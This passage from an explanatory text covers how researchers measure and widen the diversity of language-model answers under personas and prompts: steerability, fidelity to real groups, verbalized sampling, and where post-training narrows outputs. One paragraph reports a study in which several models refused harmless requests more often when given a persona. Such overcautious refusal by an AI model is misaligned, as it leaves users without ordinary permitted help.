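A shuffling test can show that the farmer and nurse prompts change a model's answers, but not that the answers become more like those of farmers and nurses. Suppose a model gave a nurse's answers when told to play a farmer and a farmer's answers when told to play a nurse. Its W, B and p-value would be the same as those of a model that got both personas right.

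### Cheap routes to a high score

Answers can most easily look different by repeating the persona's details. In an invented example, a model answers the question about the empty lot as the farmer, "After thirty years of milking cows before dawn, I say plant a garden." As the nurse, it answers, "After a long night shift on the ward, I say plant a garden." The persona details make the embeddings less similar, but both answers give the same advice.

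Wang and colleagues ran into this problem when one of their measures was high for GPT-4 under randomly chosen biographies, because the answers often included extra details about the persona even after explicit identity words such as "woman" were deleted. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, removed phrases such as "As a politically conservative individual" before testing whether a classifier could recognise a persona, because those phrases would have made the task trivial. Neither kind of deletion would remove details like the cows. It is safer to label only what each answer recommends, as when estimating the floor, and compare the labels.

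Answers that make the same proposal can also differ in tone and length. In a study by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4 opened some of its answers with "Hey girl!" when it played a Black woman and "Hey buddy" when it played a White man.

A refusal also counts as a very different answer. Suppose a model gives the same advice under four of five personas, with a similarity of 0.95 between each pair of answers, and refuses under the fifth. If the refusal has a similarity of 0.25 to each of the other answers, B is (6 × 0.95 + 4 × 0.25) / 10 = 0.67 and the coverability score is 0.33. That is higher than the 0.23 for the farmer, the nurse and the shopkeeper, whose answers were real proposals.

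*No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 16 open models refused harmless requests under 15 personas. When asked to rate how offensive a text was, a Llama 2 model refused 87 percent of the time with a persona and about 75 percent without one. Refusals had almost disappeared by Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. They increased in Gemma 2, whose 9-billion-parameter version refused 13 percent of the time with a persona and almost never without one. Refusals therefore contribute less to high scores in most newer models, but a researcher should still count them separately.

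Stereotypes are harder to detect because they do change the content. When GPT-4 discussed immigration as a person with impaired vision, it described its views as "rooted more in the sounds, words, and feelings described to me". Wang and colleagues asked four models what life is like for a person with impaired vision. They used six measures to compare each model's answers with those of people who have impaired vision and those of outsiders imitating them. In 18 of the 24 comparisons, the model's answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' answers.

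### Movement and fidelity

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, distinguish movement, which is any change from a model's default answers, from fidelity, which is change towards what the prompt asked for. Checking fidelity requires independent evidence about the target. For a persona that stands for a group of people, the evidence can be the group's own answers, and the test is

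$$\Delta_g = D(P_0, P_H^g) - D(P_g, P_H^g)$$

Here $P_0$ is the distribution of the model's answers without the persona, $P_g$ is the distribution with it, $P_H^g$ is the distribution of the group's answers, and D is a distance between distributions. The formula takes the distance between the model's answers and the group's answers without the persona, and subtracts the distance with it. A positive result means the persona brought the model's answers closer to the group's.

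Suppose 70 percent of the town's farmers want a garden on the lot and the rest want a market, while the model without a persona chooses the garden 90 percent of the time. With only two options, D can be the difference between these two percentages.

| Garden share under the farmer persona | Movement from the default | Distance to the farmers | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
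| 75% | 0.15 | 0.05 | +0.15 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |

The largest movement, in the last row, leaves the model no closer to the group because it overshoots. A Δ of zero can also mean that the model already matched the group and stayed there, so it helps to report the remaining distance as well. If the prompt asks for a value or a role rather than a group's opinions, Wu and Bodhwani recommend evidence suited to that condition. For the prompt "put fairness above efficiency", people who hold that priority might judge whether the answer follows from it.

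Where groups agree, the gap between W and B should be near zero, and sometimes the personas should not change the answers. If 70 percent of both farmers and nurses want the garden and the default is already 70 percent, any change from the default makes Δ negative. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model that produces false differences on such questions amplifies stereotypes. They recommend including questions on which groups barely differ and checking that the answers stay largely unchanged.

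Δ can be positive for reasons that have little to do with the group named in the prompt. If every persona makes the model less one-sided, the farmer prompt could bring its answers closer to those of farmers, nurses and shopkeepers alike. Comparing the answers under each persona with the other groups' data can check for this. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) did so for one language model and found that its prediction for a group was typically no closer to that group's opinions than to another group's. Replacing the whole demographic identity in the prompt also barely changed the answers. On one question, people aged 18 to 29 and people aged 50 to 64 differed by 11 percentage points, but the model's answers for them differed by only 1.7 points.

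How a prompt indicates someone's group can matter more than which group it indicates. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared how far answers shifted when the prompt indicated that someone was Black or White. The shifts for the two groups had a correlation of about 0.98 when both were indicated by the same type of cue, such as a name or an explicit description, but the correlation was only about 0.66 for the same group under different types of cue. A study that used names for one persona and descriptions for another could therefore mistake the effect of the cue type for a difference between groups.

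### The wrong amount and the wrong pattern

A set of personas can differ too little, too much, or by the right amount between the wrong groups. da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, separate these failures using the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. They divided respondents into as many as 687 groups by country, survey year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. Models then answered four of the survey's questions as members of each group, and the researchers calculated three scores:

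- *Accuracy* is one minus the average distance between a group's real answers and the model's answers for it.
- *Adaptability* compares the typical distance between groups in the model's answers with the typical distance in the survey. Half the real distance and twice the real distance both score 0.5.
- *Structure* is the rank correlation between the two sets of distances, with negative values counted as zero. It is high if the groups that differ most in the survey also differ most in the model's answers.

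The study covered 164 combinations of model version, question and way of obtaining the answers. Median accuracy was 0.83, but median structure was only 0.06. Giving every group the survey's average answer would have matched or beaten the models' accuracy in 157 of the 164. Most of the accuracy therefore came from being near the average rather than from reproducing the differences between groups.

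Among the 52 combinations that used models without the study's extra training, 43 showed too little difference between groups and nine showed too much. Only one of those nine had a structure score above 0.1. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, so the problem is not limited to old or small systems. Some of the low structure may come from sampling error in the survey, because estimates of the distances between small groups are noisy. Structure scores also need to be read alongside accuracy, because a model that reversed the answer scale for every group would keep all the distances between groups and get a perfect structure score.

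Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, found that the same models' answers differed too much or too little between countries, depending on the prompt. They had four open models answer questions about values and personality as people from several countries, with 300 simulated respondents per country. They then divided the divergence between countries in the simulated answers by the divergence in real people's answers. When the prompt named only the country, the simulated divergence was 184 to 501 percent of the human level. With detailed personas built from a fixed list of attributes, it was 14 to 59 percent.

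The detailed personas usually came closer to each country's human answers than the country-only prompts did, even though they differed too little between countries. Choosing the prompts that produced the largest differences would therefore usually have meant choosing the less accurate ones. The country-only prompts may exaggerate differences partly because the model's answers vary little under a single prompt. If a model gives nearly the same answer all 300 times, a slight national leaning becomes near-unanimity. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that the detailed personas may differ too little partly because they drew the personas' attributes without regard to country. Their ratio also ignores direction, so two countries could swap positions without changing it.

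*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* tested whether groups that disagree more in reality also get more different answers from a model. The correlations were weak or negative. For GPT-4o on how much people liked websites, the correlation was −0.37, meaning that groups with more disagreement tended to get more similar answers.

### What steerability scores measure

Many studies of steerability test whether a model follows the prompt, without comparing its answers with those of a real population. Liu and colleagues gave each persona a demographic group and a stance, such as a political liberal who supports more military spending. Seven models wrote statements as each persona, and GPT-4 judged which side of the issue each statement supported. The steerability score was the percentage of statements that took the persona's side. For Llama-based models, the score was 81.1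 percent after training on example answers alone, 87.8 percent with direct preference optimization (a simpler form of preference training), and 90.3 percent with RLHF.

The models were less reliable when the stance was unusual for the group. On political topics, they took the requested side 92.5 percent of the time when it was typical of the group and 75.9 percent of the time when it was unusual, where they sometimes reverted to the stereotype. Unusual stances are common in real life. Liu and colleagues calculated that 44.5 percent of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side.

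The more steerable models also portrayed each persona with less semantic diversity, by up to 58.2 percent. Only GPT-3.5-Turbo's average comes near that figure. The RLHF versions of Llama 2 had 22 and 32 percent less diversity than models of the same size trained only on examples, though differences in training data may explain part of this.

Liu and colleagues measured this diversity as the mean cosine distance between statements under the same prompt, so it corresponds to 1 − W. For the larger Llama models, the distance was 0.535 after training on examples and 0.415 after RLHF. Since 1 − B is the sum of 1 − W and W − B, the RLHF model would have a lower coverability score unless its gap between personas, W − B, was at least 0.12 larger, so a model could score lower even if it followed its personas better.

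Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, measured how far a prompt shifts a model from its baseline. They put principles such as "Peace is extremely important" in the prompt, then asked whether the model would say various other statements. Their *steerability index* for a positive direction, such as towards agreeableness, is

$$\gamma^{+} = \frac{D(p, \hat p^{+}) - D(p^{+}, \hat p^{+})}{D(\hat p^{+}, \hat p^{-})}$$

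where p describes the baseline answers, p⁺ the answers after steering, and the two distributions with hats describe a model that always answers in the positive or the negative direction. As a rough illustration, suppose a model gives the agreeable answer 80 percent of the time by default. If a prompt raises this to 95 percent, the index is (0.20 − 0.05) / 1 = 0.15. It could not have exceeded 0.20, since the model started near that end of the scale.

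Like Δ, the index is the distance to a target before conditioning minus the distance after. But its target is an extreme rather than human evidence, so a model gets the best possible score by giving the agreeable answer every time. Few agreeable people would do that, and Miehling and colleagues note that they did not study caricature. Xiao and colleagues' most faithful models illustrate the risk of caricature, because they pushed people with high and low levels of a trait to opposite ends of the scale.

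A prompt can also change things it did not mention. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, asked models to rewrite texts and scored every text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. A text is then a point in a four-dimensional *goal space*. Let z₀ be the original text, z* the requested result and ẑ the model's result. The error z* − ẑ splits into a part e∥ along the requested direction and a part e⊥ at right angles to it:

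$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{\|e_{\parallel}\|}{\|z^{*}-z_0\|}, \qquad \text{side effects} = \frac{\|e_{\perp}\|}{\|\hat z-z_0\|}$$

Suppose a user asks for a text to be 0.4 harder to read with the same formality, and the model makes it 0.3 harder and 0.4 more formal. The increase in difficulty is 0.1 less than requested, so miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. The text has moved a total distance of 0.5, and the unrequested change in formality is 0.4, so the side-effect score is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. An embedding distance would combine the requested and unrequested changes in one number.

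Larger models were better calibrated, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to 0.455 with 70 billion. Side effects hardly improved, and even Llama 3.3, the best in its family, had a median score of 0.718. Models tended to make a text more formal when the prompt only asked them to make it harder to read, and telling them not to change anything else did not solve the problem. The method suits style instructions better than personas, because someone has to decide which changes are unwanted. If the nurse's answer is less formal than the farmer's, this could be a side effect or part of a faithful portrayal.

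### Whether persona effects carry over

In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked whether a persona's measured effect predicts its effect with new questions, models and wordings. They varied 57 persona attributes, such as tolerance for risk, one at a time and recorded how each change shifted the odds between two answers. They did this for seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each pair made up of a base model and a version with further training.

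For each pair, the researchers used 181 questions to estimate *gains*, multipliers that describe how training strengthened or weakened an attribute's effect. They then tested the gains on 45 new questions. In two of the seven pairs, separate gains for different attributes and tasks predicted the new answers significantly better than a single multiplier for everything, so training had changed some persona effects more than others. In one model, it strengthened most effects but weakened the effect of gender.

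The gains transferred poorly between models. Gains taken from another pair and adjusted only for overall strength predicted worse than a single multiplier in 40 of 42 tests, and significantly worse in 29. After the researchers reworded the prompts, newly estimated gains predicted better than the old ones in all six pairs tested. Zhou and colleagues call persona effects "predictable without being portable". In the base models, an attribute inside a full character profile had only 2 to 10 percent of the effect it had on its own. A coverability score obtained with one-line personas is therefore weak evidence about another model, or about the same model with detailed profiles.

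Zhou and colleagues also compared models with American survey data. In six of eight comparisons, the version that responded more strongly to personas matched people less well. The more responsive version was always the one with further training, so responsiveness may not be the cause. When the researchers used human data to adjust how extreme each model's probabilities were, the gap almost disappeared.

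That adjustment cannot change which group a model places higher on a question. In a separate test, models got the direction of a difference between groups right only 57 to 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Two halves of the human sample agreed on the direction 95 percent of the time, so survey noise explains little of the models' error. Exaggerated differences therefore look easier to correct than differences in the wrong direction.

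In 2024, Liu and colleagues showed that preference training helped models take the side a prompt named. This is useful when the prompt states the opinion, but a prompt that says only "You are a nurse" leaves the model to supply one, and the newer studies show that models often supply the wrong one. Even answers that match the overall average may be wrong for particular groups. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* found that personas brought no consistent overall gain but could shift errors from some groups to others.

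### When only variety matters

Someone who uses personas to get more ideas may not care whether real nurses would agree with the nurse persona's answer. If a town wants twenty possible uses for the lot, a market is a useful suggestion whichever persona produced it. Fidelity to the persona matters once someone uses the persona labels, for example if the town reports that "nurses preferred the garden". If shuffling the labels among the answers would make no difference to the user, fidelity doesn't matter.

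Wang and colleagues similarly consider personas easier to justify for widening a range of ideas than for replacing human participants. They use "diversity" for how much the answers differ from each other and "coverage" for the number of distinct answers, so their coverage measure doesn't involve a human reference set. They compared demographic personas with random biographies, personality types, political leanings and star signs on three open-ended questions, such as what harm an app for renting personalities might do.

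All four models reached their highest coverage without demographic personas. Random biographies usually did best, though repeated biographical details inflated one of the measures. The models date from 2023, but the result is consistent with Murthy and colleagues' later finding that unrelated text increased diversity more than personas did. If variety is the only goal, there is little reason to risk stereotypes by using race, gender or disability in the prompts.

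Even when answers don't need to be faithful to a persona, they still need to be good. When Kumar and colleagues trained a model to imitate human advice, the effective number of approaches it used, out of five, rose from 2.3 to between 4.1 and 4.4 in the three trained versions, compared with 4.1 for people. But where a human adviser had challenged someone constructively, most of the imitations were harsh and offered no way forward. In a blind comparison, 178 people with experience of giving advice ranked each trained version above the original only about a quarter of the time. The variety here came from training rather than personas, but in both cases the count of distinct answers should include only those someone could use, and exclude refusals, repeated biographies and bad advice.

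## How far better prompts can widen the answers

A model that gives the farmer, the nurse and the shopkeeper nearly the same answer may be unable to vary its answers more, or it may only need better prompts. A low coverability score can't show which, because nobody can try every prompt. But one prompt that produces varied and sensible answers shows that the model can give them. Finding such prompts therefore supports the case for prompting, but the case for training requires tracing where the narrowing begins.

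### What the failure of one sampling method shows

Jiang and colleagues found that most of their similarity scores stayed above 0.8 under min-p sampling, and concluded in 2025 that "more generalizable solutions are needed at the model training level". Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the failure of one sampling method does not show that other changes that need no retraining, such as a different prompt, would also fail. They add that Jiang and colleagues never tested a change to training and so had no evidence that one would help.

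Min-p may also have been a poor test. Schaeffer and two other researchers had earlier reanalysed the human ratings that min-p's inventors collected, a third of which the inventors had left out of their own evaluation. They found no advantage for min-p over ordinary sampling in quality, diversity or the balance between them. If min-p doesn't increase diversity, its failure here is uninformative.

Even if min-p works as claimed, the evidence from it doesn't show that the solution has to come from training, because a sampling method changes how a model picks from its probabilities for the next word, while a prompt changes the probabilities themselves. A better reason to look to training is that Jiang and colleagues also wanted a solution that requires no effort from users. But companies can add instructions to every conversation themselves, so prompts could meet that requirement too.

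### More directions, but perhaps not more ideas

To test the effect of the prompt, Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors about twelve topics, 50 times each, using a plain request and five rewordings chosen in advance. Three of the rewordings asked for a creative metaphor, one that avoids clichés, and one inspired by an unexpected domain. The fourth told the model to think of the metaphor most language models would produce and choose something else. The fifth asked the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery.

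| | Plain request | Poet persona |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank within one model | 17.4 | 28.9 |
| Effective rank, all models pooled | 43.7 | 120.2 |
| Effective number of ideas | 3.34 | 3.99 |

The pooled effective rank nearly tripled, but the effective number of ideas, calculated from a language model's labels, rose by only a fifth. The smallest p-value for any change in the number of ideas was 0.39.

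Effective rank can be high even when most answers share one idea, as with the metaphors about time. A poet persona could raise it further without adding ideas if the answers all compared time to a river, but one river froze, another flooded a cellar and a third ran under a city. A large rise in effective rank is therefore good evidence that the prompt changed the texts, but weak evidence that it brought out new ideas.

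The small change in the idea count doesn't rule out new ideas, either. In the researchers' test, a p-value of 0.39 corresponds to eight topics moving one way and four the other, and a significant result would have required at least ten of the twelve to move the same way. The labelling model also failed to assign an idea to 39 to 45 percent of answers under the strongest rewordings, up from 20 percent. Some of those answers may have contained unusual ideas, and others may just have been unclear. Among the answers it could label, the rewordings reduced the most common idea's share from 48 percent to about 35 percent.

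Length doesn't explain the gains, because the rewording with the largest gain produced the shortest answers. Nobody rated the quality of the metaphors. The experiment shows that rewording a prompt can raise the diversity scores without retraining the model, but not whether readers would get better or more varied metaphors.

### Personas as starting points

In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) separate two reasons why a group's ideas can be alike. The members may all start from the same idea, or each may get stuck near their own first idea, which psychologists call *fixation*. The researchers had 99 people each suggest ten fitness products, one after another. They then ran 99 separate GPT-4o sessions without a persona, 99 with personas of fitness entrepreneurs, and 99 with personas of ordinary people picked at random from a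 public collection, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding.

The researchers avoided embeddings as their main measure because wording affects them. An embedding model gave a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope a similarity of 0.71, but gave two people's suggestions to eat more fruit only 0.37. Instead, the researchers had a language model sort every idea into one of 9 areas of fitness, one of 9 psychological needs and one of 10 types of product, which makes 810 possible combinations. They measured fixation by the average number of new categories that each further idea in a session added.

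| | Different combinations | New categories per further idea |
|---|---|---|
| People | 208 | 1.020 |
| No persona | 89 | 1.023 |
| Entrepreneur personas | 164 | 0.985 |
| Ordinary personas | 208 | 0.875 |

Without personas, the model was no more prone to fixation than people were, but its sessions tended to start with similar ideas. In random groups of ten, the first ideas covered 8.7 of the 28 categories, against 14.3 for people. Ordinary personas raised this to 14.1 but made each session about 14 percent narrower. A model given the persona of a retired politician, for example, keeps suggesting products for retired politicians. A coverability score calculated from one idea per persona would show the wider range of first ideas but not the narrowing within sessions.

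The researchers reduced fixation with a form of *chain-of-thought prompting*, which has a model work in steps. The model wrote ten short titles, made them bolder and more distinct, and then expanded them into full ideas. With ordinary personas added, 83 sessions produced 240 combinations, while 83 people produced 196. People who followed a similar procedure did no better than before. Part of the model's gain came from writing all ten ideas at once, since the method added less to the benefit of personas when the model wrote the ideas one at a time.

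Deng and colleagues did not assess whether the ideas were novel, feasible or useful. They repeated the experiment with newer models, and the conditions ranked in the same order. Without a persona, GPT-5.6 Sol's first ideas covered only 4.2 categories per group of ten, about half as many as GPT-4o's, so the need for varied starting points had grown.

Moon and colleagues looked for the best set of personas instead of the best single one. They compared two aims, representing a whole pool of personas and finding personas as different from each other as possible. For each aim, they tried both selecting personas from an existing pool and generating new ones. In the most successful method, a language model repeatedly rewrote the personas furthest from their neighbours and kept the rewrites that were even further away. An algorithm then chose five that were far apart. The method never used the questions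 the personas would later answer.

On Infinity-Chat questions, Gemma-4-31B's answers had a mean similarity of 0.946 without personas, 0.864 with five random personas and 0.798 with five evolved ones. One can estimate W and B from these means and the reported gap between W and B, assuming each persona supplied ten of the 50 answers. Replacing the random personas with evolved ones lowers W from about 0.92 to 0.90 and B from about 0.85 to 0.77. Roughly three quarters of the fall in B comes from a wider gap between personas, and the rest from more variation under each one.

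Moon and colleagues checked quality on another task, which asks for unusual uses of everyday objects. Evolved personas raised the spread of the answers' embeddings from 1.42 to 2.53, while a judge model's rating of their usefulness fell only from 4.30 to 4.08. A prompt written to encourage creativity raised the spread much more, to about 5.2 without any personas. Adding the evolved personas to that prompt widened the spread to 6.11, but the judge model's usefulness rating dropped to 3.38.

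### Several answers in one reply

A model can also give more varied answers if the prompt asks for several at once. When the prompt is "Tell me a joke about coffee", the model may give the same most likely joke every time, but its most likely list of five coffee jokes contains five different ones. *Verbalized Sampling* also asks the model to give a probability for each answer, on the theory that this recovers more of the range the base model learned.

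The researchers collected 30 answers to each of 100 requests for poems, for stories and for jokes. They scored diversity as one minus mean cosine similarity, here multiplied by 100. People also rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| | One answer per reply | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, embedding score | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories, embedding score | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
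| Jokes, embedding score | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Poems, human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

By the embedding score, a plain list accounts for more than half of the gain on every task. Human ratings show the same for jokes, but people saw almost no extra variety in the plain lists of stories, so asking for probabilities seems to add variety that readers notice. The quality of poems, as scored by a judge model, was roughly unchanged. Smaller models lost some quality when they had to write several answers, while larger models did better when they also reasoned step by step first.

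The method also made simulated charity donations more realistic. The researchers had models play people being urged to give, and compared their donations with those of real people. At each turn, the model listed several possible replies and a program picked one. The distribution of donations was closer to the real one than with ordinary prompting, especially for larger models.

It matters that the program made the choice, because a model may be able to write out the right spread of answers in one reply and still fail to reproduce it over many separate replies. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) names this problem in its title and tested many prompts meant to correct a model's skewed choices. One told the model how often it had picked each option, such as choosing the digit 3 in 94.5 percent of runs. Others showed it 20 examples in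 the right proportions, or had it draw a random number and look up the matching option. For the empty lot, it may work better to ask the farmer persona for five proposals with probabilities and let a program choose than to ask the farmer a hundred times for one proposal.

In *Concept-Guided Prompting Strategies Increase Diversity in LLM-Generated Recipe Populations*, Farmer (2026) had a model list 100 themes for a recipe book, then write a list of ten recipes for each theme. For comparison, the same model wrote 1,000 recipes from a prompt in which only a meaningless code changed, and another 1,000 while seeing the titles of all its earlier recipes. Farmer set the temperature to 0 so that the differences would come mainly from the prompts, and measured coverage of 168 human recipes by the nearest-neighbour rule with k = 5.

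| | Coverage | Mean pairwise cosine distance |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningless code | 13.1% | 0.335 |
| Earlier titles | 35.1% | 0.441 |
| Themes first | 47.0% | 0.564 |
| Human recipes | – | 0.671 |

The themes improved both measures, so the added spread reached more of what people cook. But even the best method missed more than half of the human recipes. Sample size can't explain this, since Naeem and colleagues' formula gives an expected coverage above 99.9 percent for a perfect model with samples of these sizes. The human recipes kept their website's formatting, which may have pushed them away from the model's recipes in the embedding space.

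Farmer tested one model in a single run and didn't check whether the recipes would be good to eat. The theme method also produced ten recipes per reply while the others produced one, so some of its advantage may come from the list format.

### How training concentrates the answers

Prompts have to work with the probabilities that training has produced. *Verbalized Sampling* explains how preference training can concentrate them even when several answers are equally good. Suppose the reward has two parts, the answer's real quality and a bonus for being typical, measured by how likely the base model finds it:

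$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$$

Putting this reward into the formula for the ideal result of preference training, with β defined as before, gives

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha\beta}\; e^{\beta r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}$$

Any positive α makes the exponent larger than 1, which favours answers that were already common. For example, suppose two proposals for the lot are equally good, but the garden has a base probability of 60 percent and the market 40 percent. If α is 0.5 and β is 10, the exponent is 6. The garden goes from 1.5 times as likely as the market to 1.5⁶, or about 11.4, times as likely, so its probability rises to 92 percent.

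To check that α is positive, the researchers used 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. The more typical answers tended to get higher helpfulness ratings, and the estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65 with two base models. These estimates use the average likelihood per word fragment, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for any particular exponent.

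Preference training doesn't always account for most of the lost variety. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* tracked three lines of models trained from the same 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base, over 15 tasks. One line learned to reason from examples written by two teacher models. Another learned from a wider range of sources. The third went straight to reinforcement learning, without example answers or preference training. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's embedding diversity.

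| | Imitating examples | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two teachers | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Many sources | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Preference training reduced diversity only slightly in the models with two teachers because they had little left by then. The models with many sources started from the first stage of the two-teacher line and regained some of the diversity lost there, which suggests that more varied examples can partly undo the narrowing. Reinforcement learning alone kept nearly all the diversity, but those models solved only 50 to 61 percent of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93 and 80 percent for the other two lines.

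Some of the lost variety was wrong answers. When the researchers counted only correct answers, less than a tenth of the loss remained on one programming test, but 83 percent remained on a test of following instructions. For stories, which have no single correct answer, the finished models kept well under half of the base model's diversity, but a judge model rated their stories better in more than 97 percent of comparisons.

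The study concludes that the collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", that is, without retraining the model. Its main evidence is that diversity didn't recover when the researchers stopped the reasoning models from writing out their reasoning before answering. This conclusion has the same weakness as the argument from min-p, because the study tried no personas, lists or requests for variety. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that its prompt raised diversity after every stage of post-training and recovered 66.8 percent of the base model's diversity. Prompts can therefore restore much of the diversity that training removed, though they didn't restore all of it in that experiment.

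### What base models already prefer

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) trace the narrowing back further, to the base model. They found that answers to Infinity-Chat questions were already very similar after models had been trained to imitate examples, and that later training stages made them only slightly more similar. They then trained a Llama base model with 8 billion parameters on about a thousand examples. Thirty of these were metaphors, none about the five topics they planned to test. The model's answers still favoured a particular comparison for each of four of the five topics.

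Next, Fortier and colleagues added one metaphor for each test topic. When the metaphor was already the model's most common one, its share rose to between 48 and 92 percent of answers, depending on the topic. When it was the sixth most common, its share stayed between 1 and 12 percent. A single example comparing time to a sandwich had no visible effect, and the model kept comparing time to a river. However, the model did learn an implausible comparison after five to seven copies of the example, so Fortier and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that training on examples can amplify a preference but not introduce one.

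They also tested base models without further training. When the prompt was just the start of a sentence introducing a metaphor about time, Llama's answers varied, and one compared time to a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of it, 87 percent of the answers compared time to a river. With the same opening, two other base models compared time to a thief in 85 and 76 percent of their answers.

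Fortier and colleagues take this as evidence that the preference was there before post-training, and that later changes to a model may not remove it. But the same result shows that four words in the prompt were enough to make varied answers uniform. If sounding like an assistant narrows the answers, a prompt that makes the model sound less like one may widen them. The experiments cover only metaphors on five topics, and the researchers didn't examine the base models' training text.

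### When people can choose only among similar answers

Narrow answers also affect later training, because preference data usually come from people choosing among a model's own answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If all the candidates are secular, a religious rater has to choose on other grounds, such as length or warmth, and the data don't record the preference for a religious reply. Adding more raters won't help, because none of them can compare a religious reply with a secular one.

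Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among replies to 60 everyday requests. The replies were written to express different values, such as traditional rather than secular ones, or self-expression rather than economic security. Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 models. Nearly all the English answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and they matched only 41 percent of people's preferences.

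Sets of four answers from one model included a traditional one only 15 percent of the time. If every request had the same chance of producing a traditional answer, that chance would be about 4 percent, since 1 − 0.96⁴ is about 0.15. Raising the temperature did not reliably increase the range of values, which is further evidence that random word choice does little to widen the answers.

The researchers' solution was to prompt the model with "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." They call this *negatively correlated sampling*, because one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

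| Sets of four with at least one answer expressing | Separate answers | Four answers from the new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional values | 15% | 60% |
| Economic and physical security | 30% | 53% |

The prompt names none of these values, so the models could already express them but seldom did by default. Zhang and colleagues tried to steer models towards each value with four methods, one based on prompts and three on training. All four worked better with candidates from the new prompt. Candidates that one model generated with this prompt were more useful than separate answers from 21 models. In these comparisons, a judge model assessed whether the answers expressed the intended value, not how good they were otherwise.

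The researchers used the method to collect the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by people in the five countries. In this case, a better prompt supports a change to training, rather than replacing it, by supplying the varied answers needed to teach a model what different people want.
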